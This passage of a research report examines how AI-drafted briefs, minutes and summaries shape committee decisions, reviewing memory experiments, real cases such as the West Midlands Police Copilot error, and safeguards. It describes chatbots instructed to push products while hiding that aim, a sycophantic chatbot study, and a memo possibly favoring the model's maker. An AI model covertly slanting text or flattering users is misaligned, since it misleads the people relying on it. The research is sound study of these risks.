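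Half of the students took a memory test before choosing. The pamphlet covered two treatments, and they remembered fewer of the facts it left out about those two than comparable facts about the two it didn't cover. Of the 48 students, 33 made the choice that this forgetting would predict, compared with the 24 expected by chance.

Those choices may have a simpler explanation than forgetting. Listing advantages may leave a good impression of a treatment even if none of them applies to Laura, and listing disadvantages may leave a bad one. The memory test gives some evidence for forgetting, because students who showed more of it were more likely to choose as predicted, but only 24 students took the test.

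If the effect applies to minutes, mentioning the crossing briefly could be worse than leaving it out. Minutes that include its running cost but not its benefits might make the benefits harder to remember for members who attended the meeting and could otherwise have corrected the record.

Some of the studies that Coman and colleagues cite found that this kind of forgetting lasted no more than a day, while others still found it after a week. Even a day could be long enough to affect a committee whose members read the old minutes the night before they meet. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the forgetting only for words that come easily to mind as examples of their category. In *Does a Sense of Social Presence During Conversation Affect Student's Shared Memory?*, Zhu and Zhang (2021) found equal forgetting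 with a live speaker and one on video, but they cite a study that found none with a sound recording. People who have time to think through everything they know may even remember the omitted facts better, so the minutes could help a careful reader.

### Speaking for the notetaker

Gadi Evron and the security expert Bruce Schneier predict in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (2025) that some people will phrase their remarks to suit the AI notetaker instead of trying to persuade their colleagues. This would be less open than a councillor asking the clerk to minute an objection, where everyone knows the purpose. It would matter because, Evron and Schneier write, people treat the AI's summary as "impartial evidence" when they need to check what happened. The article gives no figures on how often people tailor their remarks this way.

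There is evidence that people change how they speak when an AI is taking notes, but for innocent reasons. Of the 30 clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed, 18 described doing so. When a patient points to a rash, for instance, the clinician might say aloud that it is on the right arm so the software records it. Others sum up the plan at the end of the visit. Guo and colleagues don't know how well this works and call for studies. They also worry that it could make conversations less natural, or harder to follow if doctors use more jargon to help the software. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), one doctor found describing an examination aloud "a little bit awkward", and another wondered whether particular phrases would change what the software wrote.

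Someone could plausibly influence AI-written minutes on purpose, because the order and wording of source material can affect a model's output. But the experiments that show this used news articles, speeches and product descriptions. They didn't test whether someone in a meeting can deliberately get a point into the minutes, or whether doing so changes a later decision.

Anyone who can give the notetaker instructions after the meeting can influence the record much more easily. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026) describes a doctor who waits until the patient has left, then tells the software to add that the patient has "very significant health anxiety". This may be an honest clinical judgment, but the patient wasn't there to dispute it. In many committees, members approve the minutes at the next meeting and can object to an addition or omission. This is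 only a partial remedy, because by then they may be comparing the minutes with memories that the minutes have already changed.

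## Real decisions in which AI-written text played a part

Documented cases are poor evidence of how much an AI-written text affected a decision, because each case has only one text and one outcome. An experiment can give groups different texts and compare their decisions. Documented cases can still show who used AI to write the text, who relied on it and how people found out that AI was involved.

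### West Midlands Police and the invented match

Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans were banned from their football club's match at Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of large events, and the group had agreed. By January 2026, it was known that a police report to the group mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, and that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The dates don't fit the explanation that this error caused the ban.

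The chief inspector of constabulary described the sequence of events in a letter to the Home Secretary on 14 January. Cooke (2026) drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings for *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, and stressed that the views in it were preliminary.

| Date (2025) | What the police gave the group | Cooke's assessment |
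|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing | Accurate in substance, apart from a discrepancy about burned flags |
| 10 October | A letter from the commander in charge of strategy | Some false statements and an unbalanced account of earlier disorder in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | A spoken briefing, at the meeting where the group confirmed the ban | Free of the letter's errors and of those that came later |
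| 24 October | A written report from the commander in charge of planning | Repeated errors from the letter and added others, including the invented match |

The group was therefore told about the invented match eight days after confirming the ban. Its chair had asked for the written report after heavy public criticism, and wanted the group to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report may have helped to keep the ban in place, but the group can't have relied on it for its 16 October decision.

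However, Cooke adds that the commanders would have had the errors in mind when they decided to recommend the ban. The letter doesn't date the Copilot search, so those errors could have included the match. But the sentence Cooke quotes from the report gives only the opponent, the competition and the date. It doesn't mention any trouble, so it is hard to see how it would have persuaded anyone to ban the fans.

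#### The other errors

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the same report and doesn't trace any of them to AI. They probably mattered more than the one about the match, because most concerned the behaviour of Maccabi's fans when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

According to the report, the fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police told inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in. The claim of "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" was based on one reported assault on one driver. The report also described "several" injured police officers, but there was only one, who had hearing loss. It put the number of Dutch officers on duty at 5,000. The Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

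Turning one incident into several resembles the broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee found in models' summaries of medical research, but as far as anyone has shown, people did it here without a model's help. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police on 1 October took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, and nobody recorded the call. This was an extreme form of uncertainty absorption, since the evidence behind the conclusions no longer existed.

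Cooke blames confirmation bias. The police expected Maccabi's fans to cause trouble, and this affected what they told the group and how forcefully they said it. They also sent an unusually large and senior delegation to the meetings. In Cooke's view, the police left the group "little or no option but to accept" that a ban was the only way to protect the public. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

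The force had staff to check this kind of material, but some of the information in the report never went through the intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing it. Unchecked claims by people were already getting into the report the same way Copilot's error did. Even if Copilot had given the right answer, the report would still have exaggerated the violence in Amsterdam.

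The report's errors also spread beyond the group. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report, and Cooke concludes that this led to misleading public statements.

#### How the error came to light

Someone leaked the report to the press, and on 23 November *The Sunday Times* reported that the Dutch police did not recognise some of its claims. Finding out that AI was involved took longer. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January. Another interviewee from the force then contradicted him, describing the match as "an AI hallucination". Anyone could discover that the match was fictional by checking a list of fixtures, but connecting it to Copilot required a witness.

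Guildford stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). On 26 August, the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff over the ban. Prinsley (2026), in *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders*, describes the allegations as gross misconduct. These are still allegations, and the watchdog's announcement covers the planning of the whole match. The Copilot search was a small part of that planning.

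### ASIC v Bekier

Human-written papers for the board of the Australian casino company Star Entertainment hid a serious risk. No AI-written text is known to have misled the board, but the judge in the case also discussed what happens when directors use AI to get through such papers.

The regulator's account, ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), shows that the case was about money laundering and criminal activity. Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls. Bekier and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also failed to tell the board about the misuse of China UnionPay bank cards. Customers used these cards to obtain more than A$900 million between 2013 and 2019, although the card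 company prohibited their use for gambling. Lawyers Weekly's *Star’s senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds* (2026) reports that the court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing a corporation for six years. Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

#### Oversized board packs

The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some crucial papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee was critical of this argument, according to Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) in *The role of AI in corporate governance*. Lee relied on an earlier judgment that a board can control the information it receives, and held that directors can't use the volume of their papers as an excuse.

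Lee was just as critical of the people who prepared the papers, and called the packs "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps". The AICD explains that Lee thought such a pack was officially meant to inform the board but also unofficially protected the people who wrote it from criticism, because they could always point to the page where they disclosed the problem.

The non-executive directors won anyway because the law allows them to rely on managers. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes the rule that Lee applied. Directors may rely on information from management without checking it, unless they know of something that makes this unreasonable or would have known of it with ordinary care. At Star, relevant information was sometimes in the board packs, but in an appendix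 or understated in the chief executive's reports, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. The directors had no reason to stop trusting what they read.

This is better evidence of the power of a summary than most of the AI cases. Capable, well-paid people had some of the relevant facts in their papers but didn't get a clear warning from those papers.

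#### AI summaries and directors' duties

Lee's remarks on AI are obiter, meaning the decision didn't depend on them, but they are the first from an Australian court on the subject. Lee did not object in principle to directors getting help from AI. In a passage quoted by Shadow AI Watch (2026), Lee worried about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries, without a policy agreed by the board.

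Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) highlights another of Lee's points, that managers must give directors papers they can digest without an AI summary. Otherwise AI could make the problem of long packs worse, because managers have less reason to write a short pack if they know every director has a tool to shorten a 700-page one. In Lee's view, an AI summary is also no substitute for careful reading, and using one badly may increase a director's legal risk.

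Directors therefore remain responsible for understanding the information they receive, asking questions about it and making their own judgment. In *It's tough being a director*, the regulator's chair, Longo (2026), highlighted Lee's statement that directors can't substitute management's advice for their own examination of an important board matter.

Bell considers how existing company law might apply when AI has written the advice, but mostly declines to answer questions that might come before a court. Directors can delegate a task to a person, but an AI system isn't legally a person. The law also presumes that a director reasonably relied on advice if it came from, say, a competent employee or an expert and the director assessed it independently. Bell suggests that if the employee used AI, the director may need good grounds for believing that the employee uses it competently. Bell thinks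 it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI's recommendation could use the legal defence that protects honest business judgments.

The same omission could therefore have different legal consequences depending on who used the model. If a manager's AI-drafted paper plays down a risk, the directors may be able to argue, as Star's directors did, that they reasonably trusted the manager. That argument is much weaker if the paper describes the risk clearly and a director's own AI summary leaves it out. This is an inference from general principles, since Australia has no specific rules on the point yet.

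### Shorter cases

#### Porto Alegre's water meters

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the draft unchanged and didn't tell the other 35 councillors where it came from. They passed it unanimously in October. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role after the ordinance took effect in November. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

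Rosário told the Associated Press that the proposal would never have reached a vote if the other councillors had known that ChatGPT wrote it. If that is right, concealing the author affected the outcome more than ChatGPT's wording did. Rosário had chosen the policy before using ChatGPT, and there is no sign that the wording won over anyone who would otherwise have voted against the proposal.

The councillors were also better placed than a committee that has read only a brief, because they could read the full text they were voting on.

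#### Krafton's plan to avoid a payment

The clearest evidence that AI-written text guided a real decision comes from a Delaware lawsuit, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton*, which Bell summarises. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. When a sequel looked likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive wanted to get out of the deal. The company's legal team warned that dismissing key employees wouldn't remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive then consulted ChatGPT and followed almost all of its recommendations. The court found that Krafton had broken the agreement by dismissing those employees without valid cause and improperly taking control of the studio.

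The chief executive had deleted the chat logs, but ChatGPT's answers still became evidence at the trial. The court could therefore compare the advice with what the company did next, which is rarely possible with a committee's brief. The case is a limited guide to committees, though, because ChatGPT wrote a plan for one person, who already knew what result he wanted and had rejected advice from human experts.

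#### The health department's footnotes

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services began requiring applicants for teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices cited seven studies in support. Hennepin County in Minnesota and several other plaintiffs sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up every citation.

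Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports Talmor's results. Two of the cited articles don't seem to exist. Three other citations had real authors but the wrong journals, and the closest real articles didn't support the department's claims. For example, the notices cited a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners as evidence about adolescents' decisions. Talmor did not challenge the remaining two citations. Crosscheck says five of the footnotes "were not real", which is a little too strong for the three that garbled real articles.

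Judge Christopher Cooper wrote on 19 August that such errors are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the type of error, which doesn't establish who wrote the notices or which program they used. People can also garble references without AI.

The footnotes may not have influenced the policy at all. Congress reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and the department admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The department had apparently already chosen the requirement and needed evidence for it, so the citations look more like a later justification than a reason for the decision. Accurate citations would have supplied that evidence only if they were to studies showing that the approach worked.

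#### The Caucus Pulse memos

In November 2026, the news site *The Washington Sun* reported that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, had built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), the program processed 114,647 social media posts, mostly by House members and journalists, over about six weeks. It tracked factions among the Democrats, recorded which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks and drafted lines for him to use against Republicans.

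It also wrote memos. In September, after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, one memo recommended that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill" and suggested that he avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. One memo can't establish whether Anthropic's model favored the company, because the aide's instructions or ordinary political caution could have produced the same advice.

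If a party leader had relied on the memo, it would have significantly influenced the agenda, because the leader has a large say in whether members work on a bill at all. Jeffries' office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material. A spokesperson called it "a short-lived experiment" that the aide carried out in a personal capacity. Nothing published so far contradicts this, so Caucus Pulse's AI-written advice had no known effect on a decision.

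Walker (2026) explains in *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* that the program became public only because its source code was in an open repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If the aide had kept the code private, or just pasted the posts into a chatbot, the monitoring would probably not have been reported.

### Why slanted briefs rarely become cases

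Two of these cases involve facts or sources that didn't exist. The others came to light because an author announced what he had done, a lawsuit produced evidence, or somebody left code in public. None of the cases involves a reader noticing that an accurate AI-drafted brief was slanted. Such briefs may be rare or harmless, but the same pattern would appear if they were common and hardly anyone caught them.

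Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 AI-drafted briefs contain an invented fact and another 200 are accurate but slanted enough to matter. An invented fact has a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, and a slant has a 1 per cent chance. Then:

known cases with an invented fact = 20 × 0.5 = 10

known cases with a slant = 200 × 0.01 = 2

In this hypothetical example, ten of the twelve known cases (83 per cent) would involve invented facts, although only 9 per cent of the faulty briefs contained them. Nobody knows the real figures, but any large difference in the chance of exposure will make the more easily exposed fault overrepresented among known cases, so a list of scandals can't show which fault is more common.

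Invented facts, such as a match that didn't happen, are easier to expose than slant, and nobody can defend them. Talmor only had to search for the articles, whereas every sentence of the home care brief would pass such a check. Calling the brief slanted means judging what it should have included, and an officer could reasonably disagree with that judgment.

Another part of Cooke's inspection shows that a slant can be detected. The police press release announcing the ban mentioned the violence in Amsterdam but not the risk to Maccabi's own fans or the likelihood of wider protests. Cooke could see that this was unbalanced because a recording of the 16 October meeting showed the group discussing a range of reasons. But that check required a national controversy and an inspector with the power to obtain the recording, and few people would go to that trouble over a home care contract.

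Exposure also depends on someone having a reason to challenge the decision. The plaintiffs in the health department case had grants at stake, and the dispute over Krafton's payment was worth up to $250 million. A brief that has persuaded the whole committee is the least likely to be checked again, because everyone is content with the decision and has little reason to go back to the file.

The same selection leaves out good results. If a model finds the in-house option on page 212 after a tired officer has missed it, the committee has a better discussion and no newspaper reports it. So we can't tell from the known cases whether AI-drafted briefs are worse than the ones people wrote before. Researchers could get a fairer picture by choosing briefs at random, including some written without AI, and comparing each with its file whether or not anyone had complained.

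## Whether people notice, and which safeguards work

Most people are poor at noticing that AI wrote a committee brief, that the brief is slanted, or that their own view has shifted after reading it, though some are very good at recognising AI's style.

### Noticing that AI wrote the text

Most readers do little better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which people judged AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and others in which training raised accuracy to about 55 per cent. Those experiments used old models, but readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) also could not distinguish news text by any of six models from human writing.

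People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI text than people who rarely or never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge 60 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 56.7 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI. The five frequent users caught 92.7 per cent and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones. Over 300 articles, including some by newer models, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. The frequent users looked for overused words such as "crucial" and for vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to treat any neutral tone as a sign of AI, and by that standard they would suspect nearly every council paper.

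Similarly, 19 language model researchers averaged 87.6 per cent across nine languages in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), which treats their score as an estimate of the best that people can do.

Technical knowledge may not be enough to recognize AI-written summaries, though. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three kinds of research abstract: the original, one written by a small Llama model, and the original rewritten by that model. The readers could not reliably tell them apart but were confident in their guesses. They rated the rewritten abstracts highest. An AI-drafted brief that an officer has edited also mixes human and AI writing, whereas every article in the test by Russell and colleagues came from one or the other.

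People were no better at detecting AI in live discussion. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into online groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AI members. Participants correctly identified 30.8 per cent of the AI members but also mistook 27.6 per cent of the humans for AI. The AI's manner affected the groups even after the researchers controlled for how well people had detected it.

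### Noticing that the text leans

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. Of the participants who used a search engine that listed promoted books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2 per cent chose one, and only 22.3 per cent reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its aim, 14.6 per cent reported noticing bias.

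Among people who noticed that the openly pushy chatbot was promoting books, about 80 per cent of the books they named were promoted ones. They were good at identifying what was promoted once they became suspicious, but becoming suspicious was the hard part. This suggests that a committee might find more slant just by asking "which option does this brief favour?" at the start of a meeting, although nobody in the experiment got such a prompt while choosing.

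A slant is also harder to spot than a plain mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company emissions reports. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. The study used only ten tables, so one or two hard ones may explain much of the drop. But checking a brief for slant is more like applying those rules, because readers can't see what is missing unless they know what the committee needs.

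Readers' impressions of bias may not depend much on the wording either. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), conservative readers saw news articles in their original form or after an AI had edited them to reduce bias against conservatives. The edits did not significantly change how biased the articles seemed. Perhaps the edits were too slight, or the readers were judging the topic more than the words.

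### Noticing that one's own view has moved

People can't observe the opinion they would have had without the brief. Most of the people who wrote with a biased autocomplete said it hadn't influenced them, and shoppers underestimated the influence of AI summaries that had shifted their ratings.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes doesn't reliably protect people from them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people decide whether pictures of cells showed an invented disease, with advice from a supposed AI that was always wrong about one type of picture. In their third experiment, 80.7 per cent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes. Those who started with its advice still misclassified 37 per cent of the pictures of that type while they had the advice and 33 per cent after it stopped, compared with 7 per cent for people who had not seen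 the advice.

Salvi and colleagues told participants afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, from a little over a third. Some who kept it presumably liked the book, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot was still influencing them. But it suggests that a committee that learns after the vote that its brief was slanted may well stand by its decision.

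### How often people check AI output

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked 319 people who used AI at work every week for examples of how they used it. They gave 936 usable examples and reported thinking critically in 555 of them, or 59 per cent.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of thinking critically. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of scrutinising a text at one level of confidence would have a 60 per cent chance at the next level up and 43 per cent at the one after that. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's answer, were more likely to scrutinise it. The home care officer, who hasn't read the forecast, has little basis for that kind of confidence and so is probably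 less likely to scrutinise the AI's text.

These are correlations between people's own reports, and "critical thinking" included things like rewording a request. People's explanations are more useful for committees. Fifty-five people mentioned tasks too trivial to need much thought, including summarising the minutes of a meeting. Forty-four said they lacked time. Eleven said that checking wasn't part of their job, including a marketer whose colleagues verified the text later. In the committee, the officer may expect the members to check the brief while the members assume the officer already has.

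### Seven safeguards

No published study has tested whether any of these safeguards protects a committee from a slanted AI brief. The table shows the closest research.

| Safeguard | Closest tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI authorship | Individuals | Readers may distrust accurate text |
| Recording a view before reading | Individuals, using related procedures | Time, and attachment to a first opinion |
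| Circulating independent summaries | None: untested advice | More to read |
| Linking claims to sources | None for slant: untested advice | Time, and false reassurance |
| Telling the model to keep dissent and doubt | AI output only, without readers | Longer and less confident text |
| Naming a person who answers for the text | None for accountability: untested advice | Staff time |
| Appointing a devil's advocate | Groups | Members may feel less free to speak |

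#### Labelling AI authorship

A prominent "AI-generated" label, meant to make people more sceptical, did not make a chatbot less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the prominent label. Almost everyone remembered the label, but 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so it gave them little new information.

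A committee might not know that AI wrote its brief, so a label could have more effect there. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labelled policy messages persuaded people about as well as unlabelled ones.

More explicit warnings can change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less but left them about as sure that they were in the right. The results don't rule out a small benefit. The warnings about biased autocomplete had failed in much the same way.

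One kind of disclosure did reduce the shift, to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. An ordinary brief has no secret aim to reveal, but an officer could attach the request they typed and a list of the files they uploaded, though nobody has tested this with a brief. Members would then see whether the officer had asked for "a summary" or for "the case for renewal".

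Labels can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. Akpinar and colleagues cite a set of 13 experiments in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that labels made content seem less accurate (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). The Debrief describes a study in which disclosure made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. An officer who expects a label to reduce the committee's trust has a reason to leave it off.

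#### Recording a view before reading

Members who write down their view before reading the brief can see afterwards whether their view has changed. Their errors also stay independent for longer, which makes the group's average more accurate.

The third experiment by Vicente and Matute seems to count against this. Half of the participants judged 40 pictures alone before the AI's advice appeared. They got 7 per cent of the critical type wrong on their own and 37 per cent wrong once they had advice, so starting alone did not protect them. But they had only practised the task. They never recorded an answer to a picture before seeing the advice on it, whereas a committee member would commit to a judgment on the case in hand first.

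Glickman and Sharot's participants answered every time before they saw the AI's judgment, but their first answers still drifted towards its bias over many rounds. However, an AI summary shifted shoppers less than half as far when they had already read four customer reviews. A group member probably needs some evidence to form a view worth recording, and a few pages of the original file might be enough.

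Members who have no opinion yet can still write down what would decide the matter for them. A member who has written "renew only if fewer than one client in ten reports missed visits" will look for that number and notice that "some respondents raised concerns" doesn't give it. This takes each member a few minutes, and members may then defend what they wrote. Keeping the notes private should reduce that risk.

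#### When to ask AI for options

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, found that bringing AI in late can be worse than bringing it in early, at least when the AI supplies new options, even though a late start gives members time to think before they read the AI's text. They gave 148 teams of three a product-design task with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams could use a language model only during the search and others only during the selection.

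Experts rated the early-access teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations more creative than the late-access teams' proposals. Late access brought no detectable gain over no AI. Early-access teams had about 20 ideas to choose from instead of 4, and cut them down to fewer than three proposals. Late-access teams submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, and some of the model's text went into the submission without appearing in the team's chat.

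A simple version of the researchers' model shows why timing matters. Suppose the quality of ideas is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a team can recognise its three best:

average of the best 3 out of 4 ideas = (80 + 60 + 40) ÷ 3 = 60

average of the best 3 out of 20 ideas = (95 + 90 + 86) ÷ 3 ≈ 90

If the team with four ideas keeps its best three and then adds two late ones without comparing them, its average falls from 60 to (3 × 60 + 2 × 50) ÷ 5 = 56. The late ideas are as good on average as the original four, but the team hasn't filtered out the weaker ones.

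Teams were told that the number of proposals would count towards their score, which probably encouraged them to keep late ideas. Novelty also matters more in product design than in a care contract. Still, the result suggests that the officer should ask the model to list every option in the file while the committee can still add options, which could bring the in-house service on page 212 to its attention. If a model suggests a new option on the night of the vote, the committee should give it the same comparison as the others or leave it for another meeting.

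#### Circulating independent summaries

A committee that received both summaries of the Mill Lane consultation would see 70 supporters in one and 42 in the other. Both numbers are correct, and the difference would help members notice the 28 people who wanted exemptions.

How much a second summary helps depends on whether it shares the faults of the first. If two drafts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

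typical error of their average = typical error of one draft × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

If two drafts are each typically wrong by £100,000, their average is typically wrong by £71,000 when their errors are independent (*r* = 0), but by £95,000 when *r* = 0.8, so in the second case the extra draft hardly helps. Two drafts from the same model are likely to be closer to the second case, and changing models may not be enough, because different models share some tendencies. A second summary by a person who has read the file should be more independent. Giving the model the documents in reverse order takes less work and can show the effect of order, but it won't reveal a slant that appears in both versions.

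The formula covers numbers, and nobody seems to have tested what groups do with two conflicting briefs. Groups may notice what each brief omits, or each member may quote the brief they prefer. Two briefs also take twice as long to read, and some members already skim one.

#### Linking claims to sources

A link beside each claim to its source makes checking quicker. The link beside the £400,000 figure would open the page of the consultant's forecast that gives the range, and a member who followed it would see the problem at once.

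People may not open the sources that an AI cites. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 23 of the 319 workers described checking those sources, while 114 described comparing the AI's answer with other sources. They answered in their own words, so more of them may have checked links without mentioning it. An AI summary can also influence readers even when the evidence is easy to reach, as it did in the experiment that put the summary on the same page as its search results.

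A bigger weakness of links is that they lead only to the pages the brief cites. A member could open every link and find every claim correct without reaching page 212, so a page full of working links may make an incomplete brief look thorough. A list of the sections of the file that the brief doesn't cite would help, and software could easily produce one.

#### Telling the model to keep dissent and doubt

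General instructions to be accurate or fair have a poor record, while working in steps under fixed headings did better. Instructions therefore probably work better when they ask for things the officer can check against the file, such as listing every option with its page number, giving the range for every forecast, and stating how many people held each view. But researchers have mostly tested instructions by examining the AI's text, so it isn't known whether the better versions change decisions. The better versions also produce longer briefs, and people tend to like drafts less when they sound less confident. A brief that gives every objection its own paragraph can also mislead by making a view held by two people look as important as one held by seventy.

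#### Naming a person who answers for the text

Putting a person's name on a brief is meant to give them a reason to look for omissions they would later have to explain. Some of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues do behave this way. Of these workers, 116 were motivated by wanting to avoid bad outcomes, including a pharmacist who double-checked a document because a mistake could lead to suspension. But a name on the brief might also encourage everyone else to stop checking.

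The experiment by Beck and colleagues tested ways to improve human review, though not accountability itself. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was only 75 pence. Half of the reviewers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the others, presumably because each rejection meant extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. If missed errors are the main worry, reviewers should be able to mark a sentence as doubtful without rewriting it.

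Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about attitudes, and sceptics may differ in other ways that explain the result. Even so, the most enthusiastic AI user in the office may be the wrong person to sign off the brief. Whoever signs it off needs time to read the important parts of the file, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

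#### Appointing a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option so that the group hears objections it might otherwise overlook. Groups in the professor experiment made better choices with an AI that sometimes did this, though its summaries or nudges may have caused the improvement.

Yan and colleagues tested this downside more directly. Some of their hidden AI members were supportive, and others were contrarian, questioning and challenging what people said. In groups with two humans and one contrarian AI, psychological safety (how free members feel to speak up) was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups. Independent raters also judged discussions with contrarian AIs to be worse. Supportive AIs improved the discussion without reducing psychological safety.

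Those participants didn't know that the contrarian was playing a part. A committee that openly appoints a contrarian may take the criticism less personally, and that person can stop after making the point. A gentler approach would be to circulate a half-page case for the runner-up option with the brief. This would take little effort and wouldn't require anyone to be disagreeable, but it is untested.

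### What the rules require in 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires providers of systems such as chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The home care officer already knows that, and the committee members read the chatbot's text without using the chatbot themselves. The Act also has labelling rules for AI-generated content, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Both duties concern where a text came from, so a clearly labelled brief could leave out page 212 and still comply.

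The EU's regulation on political advertising goes further. It requires advertisers to name their sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose whom to target. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for regulating persuasive AI, but it doesn't apply to chatbots or committee papers.

For company boards, the main guidance concerns responsibility. The Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) recommends that New Zealand boards adopt a clear AI policy, be open about using AI and keep people in charge at every stage. The institute believes *ASIC v Bekier* supports this approach. The institute's announcement doesn't discuss whether AI summaries change emphasis, omit options or leave out uncertainty.

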